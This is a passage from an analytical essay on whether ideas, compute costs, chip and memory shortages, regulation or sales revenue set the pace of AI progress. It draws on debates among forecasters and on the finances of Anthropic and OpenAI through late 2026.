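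Yudkowsky conceded more than Gwern did. He and Shulman agreed that GPT-3 counts as evidence for the people who expected scaling to work, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra pointed out that earlier research on scaling laws had predicted GPT-3's performance. Yudkowsky worried about what would come later, because betting that a trend will continue wins a little most of the time but loses a lot when the trend breaks. He would not have been very surprised if GPT-4 had matched its predicted benchmark scores and still seemed hardly any smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep following the scores. He was confident about the next hundredfold or so of scaling, but not about ten more factors of ten.

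Shulman was right about GPT-4, which was plainly better to talk to than GPT-3. Gwern's question about the multi-billion-dollar company has also held up well. Christiano's 2021 guess at the revenue from OpenAI's programming model was far too low. The graph was a good guide to how well the next model would predict text and a fair guide to how capable it would seem, but it gave very little indication of what anyone would pay for it.

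### How crowded is a field?

Small software companies are an obvious test of Christiano's distinction. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky says he cannot see how Christiano's view is consistent with the years from 1980 to 2000, when small teams kept beating big corporations. But the distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field, so a defender can always say that each small team had picked a problem nobody else was working on.

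One reply is to count all startups, not just the famous ones. If startups as a group earned 100 per cent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5, investors would be missing good ideas on a huge scale, and Christiano would be wrong. If startups earned 10 per cent with the failures included, that would look like an ordinary reward for risk. But this would only show that investors judge the odds about right on average, and progress could still jump when an unlikely idea succeeds.

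A better reply, from Christiano, is that new technologies usually start out worse than what they replace, and in a big field people notice them and invest well before they catch up. A forecaster can therefore track the performance of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Neural translation fits this fairly well. Someone paying attention could have spotted it in 2013 or 2014, before it won the competitions in 2015 and 2016. About two years' notice is useful, but it would not have helped someone making a ten-year forecast in 2010.

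It can also be surprisingly hard to find out how many people work in a field. Christiano thought ten good people might well beat Google Translate, and said that his surprise would depend on how much Google was spending on it. A reader of Shulman and Yudkowsky offered DeepL as a possible case, a small company whose translations he found clearly better than Google's. Of the studies he found, one favoured Google, one favoured DeepL and one found a draw. Another reader doubted that Google had much reason to fund its translation team. So even with a real example, nobody could establish whether the small company had won or whether the field had been crowded.

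Rob Bensinger raised a deeper objection in another discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that whether a much better algorithm is within reach is a fact about the world, like whether there is oil under a field, and that the small effects of past innovations do not change it. This is true, but the amount of past searching is still evidence about what is left to find. If thousands of well-paid people have searched an area for years, they have probably found what was easy to find, though they may all have searched the same part of it, as translation researchers largely did before 2013.

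Christiano eventually set a boundary in advance, which makes his view much easier to test. He did so in a discussion of EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. Gwern estimated that it needed roughly a quarter as much experience as its predecessor, and Yudkowsky at first thought this falsified Christiano's view. Christiano replied that gains of two- to fourfold a year were normal for that test and that few people were working on it. Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on the most powerful AI coming from mainstream research rather than from a neglected area like this one.

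Christiano agreed that something like this was "a load-bearing assumption". He expected the work that leads to transformative AI to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. A single counterexample close to transformative AI would falsify his view, and even earlier, a big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge it. Language modelling has since become one of the most heavily funded areas of research, so by his reasoning large surprises in it should now be rare.

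### Is the field waiting for ideas again?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, revived the argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He roughly divides the field's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks it is now returning to research with much bigger computers. He says a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he does not believe it would transform everything. He considers the most fundamental problem to be that models generalise far worse than people do, so a model can excel at programming contests and still reintroduce a bug it has just fixed.

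He accepts much of the commercial view for the years of scaling. Companies loved scaling, he says, because it was a low-risk investment: they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model. Research is much harder to fund because nobody can tell what it will produce. If he is right, companies can still spend an extra billion dollars of revenue on compute, but they can no longer predict how much progress will result.

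The eras are not cleanly separated. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, in the middle of Sutskever's age of scaling, and relied heavily on a new training method. He describes that change as a move from scaling one thing to scaling another, and admits that the line between scaling and making better use of resources is blurry. He also softened his claim three days after the interview, writing that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

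Since then, coding agents have improved enough to set off a surge in sales, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster early in 2026. This progress fits the softened claim but makes the original one hard to defend, unless someone found the missing idea within a few months and kept it secret.

In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would convince him that he was living in Yudkowsky's kind of world. Shulman said he would need to see huge kinks in the loss graphs for automated programming or hard mathematics problems, caused by a local discovery much bigger than the transformer rather than by larger inputs. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, so the fall in loss is a kink in roughly the right place. But the losses alone don't show whether it came from such a discovery or from a bigger training run. Part of the fall may also be catching up, since OpenAI's loss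 had barely moved for almost three years before it.

The distinction between ideas and money as drivers of progress may be becoming outdated. In July 2026 the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever co-founded, signed a public statement saying that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If models can do the research, a company can get new ideas by spending money on compute, and budgets might become a better guide to progress than Yudkowsky expects. That would depend on whether the models can find new approaches or only refine existing ones.

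Safe Superintelligence is betting on something close to Yudkowsky's view. According to The Decoder, it has raised $3 billion and plans no quick product releases. It has less compute than the largest companies, but it can spend that compute on research because it has no customers to serve. A big advance by the company would support the view that new ideas, rather than sales, drive progress. It would count less clearly against Christiano, who could fairly reply that investors had not neglected a company with $3 billion.

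## The view that costs and shortages will slow progress

The cycle in which revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better models that bring in more revenue, can also slow or stop. If each improvement costs far more than the one before, customers have to pay far more for it, and at some point they may refuse. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but they cannot buy more chips than manufacturers produce. People who hold this view think progress has been fast because spending has grown at a rate that cannot last.

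### What each improvement costs

The argument usually starts from the scaling law that Kaplan and his colleagues fitted in 2020, in which loss varies as compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by only about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

Toby Ord explains how steep this is in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy, a, as one divided by the loss, which gives

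C = k × a^20

where C is compute and k is a constant. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of what one wants from it, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 law, each of those steps would have lowered the loss by only about 19 per cent.

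Ord uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year while new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. With these methods, an improvement costs a third of what it would have cost a year earlier, but each further improvement is still as many times more expensive than the last.

This does not mean that progress has to slow down. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the law has loss falling by the same percentage every year. Progress slows when growth in the inputs slows, and the 2020 exponent gives a rough idea of how much:

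| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly fall in loss | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12% | 5.6 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 10% | 6.9 |
| none | 3× | 5% | 12.6 |

Even if compute stopped growing, loss would keep falling at a little under half the old rate, provided that researchers kept finding new methods as quickly as before. That is a big assumption, because they need compute to find and test those methods.

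### A trillion dollars for 91 per cent

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put these diminishing returns into dollars. OpenAI had published a curve showing how its models' success at programming problems improved with compute. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and worked out what other budgets would buy:

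| Training budget | Share of attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 91% |

The last two figures extend the curve beyond OpenAI's data. They imply that spending 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 cost would raise the success rate by 17 percentage points.

Lohn also pointed out that the record on this test, 94.4 per cent, was already higher than the score projected for the trillion-dollar model. The record was set by a system that adapted GPT-4, an existing model, for programming.

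Later models have made the projection look less accurate. The statistics site Our World in Data lists GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as the model with the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That is about 47 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. On Lohn's curve, that much extra compute would give a success rate in the low 80s, in percent. A model that still failed one short exercise in six could hardly have set off the recent surge in sales of coding agents. The curve projected how models built like GPT-4 would improve with more compute, and developers have since changed how they build models, most obviously by adding a lot of reinforcement learning.

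Lohn's view that growth in training compute was slowing is better supported. The compute behind OpenAI's leading models rose about eightfold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but only about threefold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. These are rough estimates, and Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure. If the slowdown is real, it is a problem for the people who predicted it, because capabilities did not slow with it. Epoch AI's index started rising faster in 2024.

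The brief also considered whether weak demand for large models might slow progress. On Hugging Face, a site where people download free models, small models were far more popular than large ones. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as the largest of the original series. If a small model is good enough for most jobs, there is less reason to pay for a bigger one. But Lohn acknowledged that the most capable models were not on the site, so the figures left out the customers who most needed those models.

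### The hourly cost of an agent

In December 2025, Ord made a different cost argument, about running models rather than training them. METR's time horizons are meant to show the best a model can do, almost regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the limit of a model's ability by the time a person would need for the same task.

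He found, using a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, that each model has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond that length, extra spending buys less and less. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its cheapest but $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the longest it could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A human software engineer also cost about $120 an hour but did not fail half the time, as the models did.

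Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. If that pattern continued, each model that set a new record for task length would at first be too expensive to be much use, and practical applications would fall further behind the records.

Ord called his evidence moderate and acknowledged its problems. He had only a few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI ones seemed to be estimates that might be several times too high. He also had not plotted hourly cost against release date, the comparison his argument most needs. Later figures for METR's time horizons are evidence against his argument. The cost of AI work relative to human work has not risen from one frontier model to the next, and horizons have kept doubling about every three months even when the AI's spending is capped at one thirty-second of what a person would cost. Ord seems to be right that pushing any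 one model to its limit is expensive, but there is now much less reason to think that progress over time has depended on doing so.

### Can value keep up with cost?

An obvious objection to these figures is that customers don't pay for lower loss itself. A small fall in loss might make a model much more useful, in which case the value of each improvement could rise as fast as its cost. Ord accepts this possibility and says that if financial returns grow faster than spending, that would explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can.

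The toy model of the commercial loop shows how strong this effect has to be. Suppose revenue is proportional to accuracy raised to some power m. Accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.05, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is

e = 0.05 × m

For revenue to grow as fast as compute, e has to be 1 and m has to be 20, which means a 1 per cent improvement in accuracy has to bring in about 22 per cent more revenue.

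Long tasks can produce effects of this size. Lohn gives the example of multiplication, where a model that writes most of the digits correctly still gets the answer wrong. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job 37 per cent of the time. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish it 90 per cent of the time. A customer might pay nothing for the first model and a lot for the second.

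The same example shows how the effect can shrink. Once a model finishes a job 90 per cent of the time, further improvement can add at most 10 percentage points on that job. To keep revenue growing, the developer has to find longer or harder jobs that customers also want done. So far it has found them, although part of the recent growth in revenue came from wider adoption.

### Erdil's case for a slower future

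The most detailed argument that this growth will slow is *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI. His middle estimate was that it would take about 20 years for AI to be able to do all the work that people can do remotely, and he gave a 30 per cent chance of this happening within ten.

He first estimated the potential market from what people earn in jobs that can be done from home. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in such jobs. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for poorer countries having fewer of them, and got about $20 trillion a year. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would reach that level. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's yearly revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each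 quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries.

Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with every doubling. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, seven doublings take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant rate of one a year.

His main precedent was the dotcom boom. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Over the next 25 years, it doubled at most twice more after adjusting for inflation.

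Erdil also thought that AI would need a huge amount of computing power to replace people. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 matched about four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, in about 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy more computing power than all human brains combined. The brain estimate is the weak point, since a better algorithm might need far less computing power. As evidence that AI was not yet that efficient, Erdil cited the industry's revenue of only about $10,000 a year for each H100 (a standard Nvidia chip) or its equivalent, which had not risen since ChatGPT appeared.

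The usual objection is that AI will speed up its own development long before it can do every office job. Erdil saw only about a 10 per cent chance that this would produce a tenfold acceleration within a decade without much more compute. He thought a researcher's job was about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that large numbers of artificial researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments. He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong".

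Erdil's forecast has had a poor start. In April 2025 he put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and by July 2026 Anthropic's run-rate revenue alone was $65 billion. Revenue per chip may be rising too. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is slower than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew in 2025. But Erdil was forecasting a slowdown over many doublings, and for ten years internet revenue growth also looked as though it would not slow.

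### Investors who want profits

*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay responding to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argues from share prices and company valuations that investors will eventually stop tolerating AI companies' losses. OpenAI was then worth about four times as much as Anthropic. It was hardly four times as likely to build an AI that transforms the world, but it had a much better-known consumer product. The essay concludes that investors were betting on the next Google or Facebook and would insist on profits in the next recession or bear market. Companies would then move people and chips from research to products, and progress would slow.

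Readers reasonably objected that investors had little power over OpenAI's management, and that the main way to raise profits quickly would be to cut the research the company's future depended on. They also argued that Google was at or near the front of the field and could pay for its research with profits from other businesses, and that the American and Chinese governments might provide funding if private money ran out.

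The essay expected the turn towards profit to come within 12 to 18 months, and in a sense it did. Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row by September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and it went public that November. But it did not have to give up on progress to make money. The essay had assumed that businesses would pay for things like customer-service agents, which need different skills from AI research. Many turned out to want coding agents, whose skills are very useful for AI research.

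Strong sales in a good year show little about what would happen in a bad one, and the large technology companies are now more exposed to a downturn than they were. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. This weakens the objection that rich companies could carry on with their own money.

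### Chips, memory and power

Chip production also limits how much computing power companies can buy. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

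Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At those rates, Anthropic's share of the stock would grow by about half every year, even if a dollar bought no more compute than before. That share would be ten times as large in a little over five years, so a company that starts with more than a tenth of the world's compute could not sustain those rates for that long.

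Memory is now the tightest bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them busy, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how demand for it has caused shortages across other industries. The head of SK Hynix, one of the main producers, expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company thinks the shortage will last until 2030. The head of the Taiwanese memory firm Team Group expects supply and demand to balance no earlier than late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

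Memory sellers benefit when customers fear a shortage, so these forecasts deserve some suspicion. High prices also encourage producers to expand. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix took in a record $78.3 billion in a single quarter. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that some investors already worry about an oversupply, and Howell raises the same risk.

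Supply can sometimes respond quickly. Broadcom makes AI chips called TPUs with Google, and *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by You, finds that the total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Newer chips are also better at running models than their raw speed suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, accounts for memory and the links between chips, and finds that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

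Electricity is another limit, and its supply is slow to expand. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. If that doubled every year, it would reach hundreds of gigawatts in three or four years, and power stations and grid connections often take longer than that to build. There is little sign of this limit in the data so far. The record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, faster than chip sales have grown.

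The 2020 scaling law implies that a compute shortage would slow progress less than one might expect. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the time needed to halve the loss would rise from 5.6 years to 6.9. The logarithmic relationship that makes each improvement require so much compute also makes the pace of improvement fairly insensitive to a shortfall. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its result above the earlier trend for reasoning models, despite the slower growth in chip supply.

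Prices are the more serious danger. In the toy model, growth eventually stops if e is below 1 and prices stop falling. If e is 0.5, compute that grew fivefold one year would grow 2.2-fold the next, then 1.5-fold, then 1.2-fold. Investors could delay this slowdown by paying more, but some of their money would go to memory makers instead of buying more compute.

### Legal limits

Governments could also slow progress directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the plan would also let government agencies or licensed testers block releases and internal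 training, and would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

This is only a proposal, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research can continue. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

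Amodei wants a law because of that race. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. A rule for every leading American company would leave their order unchanged, but it would shrink their lead over China. The Straits Times sees the gap between the 14 days Anthropic chose and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

The effect of a wait depends on how much a new model speeds up research, since the company can keep using the old one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 180 days, and each makes research 20 per cent faster than the last. A 90-day wait would reduce the research done in each cycle by about 8 per cent, and a 14-day wait by about 1 per cent. But if AI shortened the cycle to 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research until its successor was ready. A fixed wait would therefore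 slow progress only slightly at today's pace but much more at a runaway pace, as Amodei intends.

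## Do sales pay for the research?

For most of the history of language technology, its users paid for only a small part of the research. A fall in sales should slow progress if customers fund the research, but progress can continue for as long as someone else is willing to pay.

### Governments and advertisers

In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English, and American government agencies funded machine translation research for the next decade. In 1964 the agencies asked an expert group, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whether the work was worth the money. ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of human translators. US funding for machine translation fell sharply and took many years to recover.

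The committee compared the product of the research with what people could already buy, much as a customer would. Early research usually fails that test, which is a good reason to doubt that sales could have paid for it.

Public money also came before most 1990s products. Dale credits their growth largely to research programmes run by the European Union and by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In one DARPA programme, teams built systems that could answer spoken questions about air travel. Their progress led to the founding of Nuance and SpeechWorks, which became the leading makers of automated telephone systems. In text generation, Dale knew of only one company active in 1995, and it relied mostly on government contracts.

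Large sales don't always lead to much research, and grammar checking is an example. Microsoft put a checker that analysed sentence structure into Word in 1997, using technology from people who had published the early work at IBM in the 1980s. By then Word had beaten its main competitor. Dale thinks its monopoly left Microsoft with little incentive to improve the checker, and not much happened commercially until a rival, Grammarly, appeared in 2009. Microsoft began rolling out improvements in 2017, when Office had more than a billion users. People would have bought Word anyway, so a better grammar checker would have earned Microsoft almost nothing. Research depends on the revenue a company would gain by improving its product, or lose by failing to, and this can be tiny in a huge market.

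Google paid for its translation research and the work that produced the transformer in 2017 mostly with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to support them, so they needed investors until they had something to sell.

### Revenue since 2024

Revenue arrived quickly once they did. You and Bye add up the run-rate revenue of the two companies:

| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since the previous date |
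|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

The last growth figure is a yearly rate calculated from about seven months of growth. Actual growth over those months was 3.5-fold, which was remarkable for companies of this size.

Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, up 47 per cent from the second quarter, when it had grown by 144 per cent. Anthropic gave its third-quarter results in an update to its S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

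Even growth of 47 per cent a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Azhar (2026) argues in *Madness and mayhem* that the 144 per cent was the anomaly and that Anthropic has only returned to the market's pace. He puts total AI revenue at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times its level a year earlier, which is growth of about 43 per cent a quarter.

But quarterly totals lag behind events. A company that grows very fast in June will report a strong third quarter even if its sales barely rise after July. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion in late November, according to Parekh. If the two figures are comparable, Anthropic has recently been growing two- to two-and-a-half-fold a year, well below Azhar's figure for the market.

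### $50 billion or $70 billion?

OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that its run rate was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion.

The two figures differ because they treat sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so OpenAI had given them a figure calculated using Anthropic's method.

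The lower figure fits OpenAI's accounts better. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, give its third-quarter revenue as $10 billion, an annual rate of $40 billion. Sales were rising fast during the quarter, so one would expect a run rate of about $50 billion by the end of it.

The higher figure is better for comparing the two companies' sales, but the lower one is more useful for working out who pays for research, because a developer can't spend the cloud company's share. Anthropic's revenue figures likewise overstate the money it has available.

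The choice also affects the growth rate. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion to OpenAI's $70 billion gives a combined run rate of $151 billion in late November, while using $50 billion for OpenAI gives $131 billion. The total has therefore grown 4.4- to 5-fold since the start of the year. That would make growth in 2026 somewhat faster than in 2025, but well below the 7.5-fold rate that You and Bye calculated in August. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's $50 billion dates from early October and the older totals may also mix the two methods.

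### Who is paying now

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the whole of 2023 it had spent $433 million. Its revenue has recently grown even faster than that, so sales now cover a bill that they didn't cover a year ago:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
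|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $6.8 billion | about 150% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $3.4 billion | 71% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The 2025 compute figure comes from press reports collected by Epoch AI. The 2026 figures come from the filing, though the first-quarter ones are derived from growth rates and running totals given by Nolan and by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

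Expenses other than compute also affect whether Anthropic makes a profit. In the third quarter, its operating costs were $17.5 billion, and it had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. The costs included a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Reports of two profitable quarters in a row are therefore true only if one excludes costs of this kind and share-based pay.

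The much larger net losses in the headlines are a poor measure of research spending. Nolan explains that most of Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion came from an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and had to record a loss when they rose in value. The same problem affects the net loss of almost $42 billion that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports for 2025, a year in which Anthropic's total expenses were only about $10 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes the third-quarter loss largely to computing costs, which can't be right, since the loss was bigger than everything Anthropic spent on running the company, and revenue covered nearly all of that spending.

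Cash is a better guide. Sacra finds that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they used in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. And Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. It has earned nearly $40 billion in revenue since the start of 2024, so customers have by now paid much more of its bills than investors have. (This leaves out shares given to employees, a real cost that existing shareholders bear.)

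OpenAI's sales covered 38 per cent of its costs in 2025, with revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the revenue and cost figures, which come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. A full year of revenue at its October run rate would only just pay for that, with nothing left for staff. Investors are covering the gap, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March.

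So customers pay for nearly everything at one leading company, and investors pay for a large part of the other. Their best models have the same capability score, 174, in Parekh's comparison from late November. If the source of the money mattered much, the company that lives on its sales would probably be ahead, or at least on a different path. At least while it lasts, investors' money seems to fund about as much progress as customers' money does.

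Chinese developers also don't fit easily with the idea that sales set the pace. The country's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to a report by Wu and Ho summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Yet they are close enough behind that Americans worry a 90-day wait would shrink the lead. But following may be much cheaper than leading, so this doesn't show that a company could stay at the frontier on a tenth of the revenue.

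### Research and customers

A company's compute bill covers both serving customers and research. Compute for serving customers earns money now, while research compute earns money only if it leads to a better or cheaper model. Revenue leads to better models only if the company spends some of it on research.

At Anthropic, sales pay for much of the research. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. That is at least $4.5 billion for research and less than $3 billion for customers. Revenue was about $16.4 billion, more than five times the cost of the compute customers used, and the remainder was enough to cover all of the research compute.

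Sales don't always pay for research. Elon Musk said in November that the cost of serving Grok Bot, an agent that runs continuously, was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Rubio-Licht. A product that costs more to serve than it earns takes money away from research, however popular it becomes.

Research compute also covers many kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, one of three measures the public could use to follow the pace of AI development. For one week in July, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute and research driven by AI about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical.

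The split of compute between research and customers can shift quickly when compute is scarce. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic didn't have enough capacity for its paying customers, who ran into outages and usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes how Anthropic rationed tokens during the busiest weekday hours. Over the same half-year, the company spent more on research compute than on serving customers. It was giving up some immediate revenue, presumably because it expected better models to earn more later.

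### Promises to pay

Anthropic has yet to receive most of the compute it has agreed to buy. Its spending commitments total $895 billion, of which it expects to incur about $448 billion before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

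These payments are large compared with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, but they are spread over many years. Those due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute. To keep compute at 58 per cent of revenue, it would need revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter rate. It would reach that level in about a year and a half if revenue doubled every year. If revenue stopped growing now, the payments would exceed the company's total revenue.

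Anthropic warns in its filing that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized", because most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave, while its compute contracts last for years. A developer that only spent last year's sales could respond to a bad year by buying less, but one with commitments on this scale would still have to pay, probably by cutting research that isn't under contract or by asking investors for more money.

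Some of the AI developers' investors are also their suppliers. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's compute over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and perhaps another $20 billion later (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, received close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025. Such deals make outside funding look more independent than it is. If demand for AI fell, the suppliers' sales would fall just when the developers needed more money from them. But the full $25 billion from Amazon would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend, so the deal makes sense for Anthropic only if it expects much higher sales.

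### Which came first?

At first, investors and lenders funded the spending in expectation of sales, and revenue surged only later. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about twice its revenue, and that November it announced $50 billion of data centres when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study of whether a lack of finance will hold back frontier developers, and concludes that it is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

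By April, Anthropic's revenue run rate had more than tripled to $30 billion, and the company was short of compute. Amodei told a developer conference in May that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power, according to the *New York Times* report that Parekh quotes.

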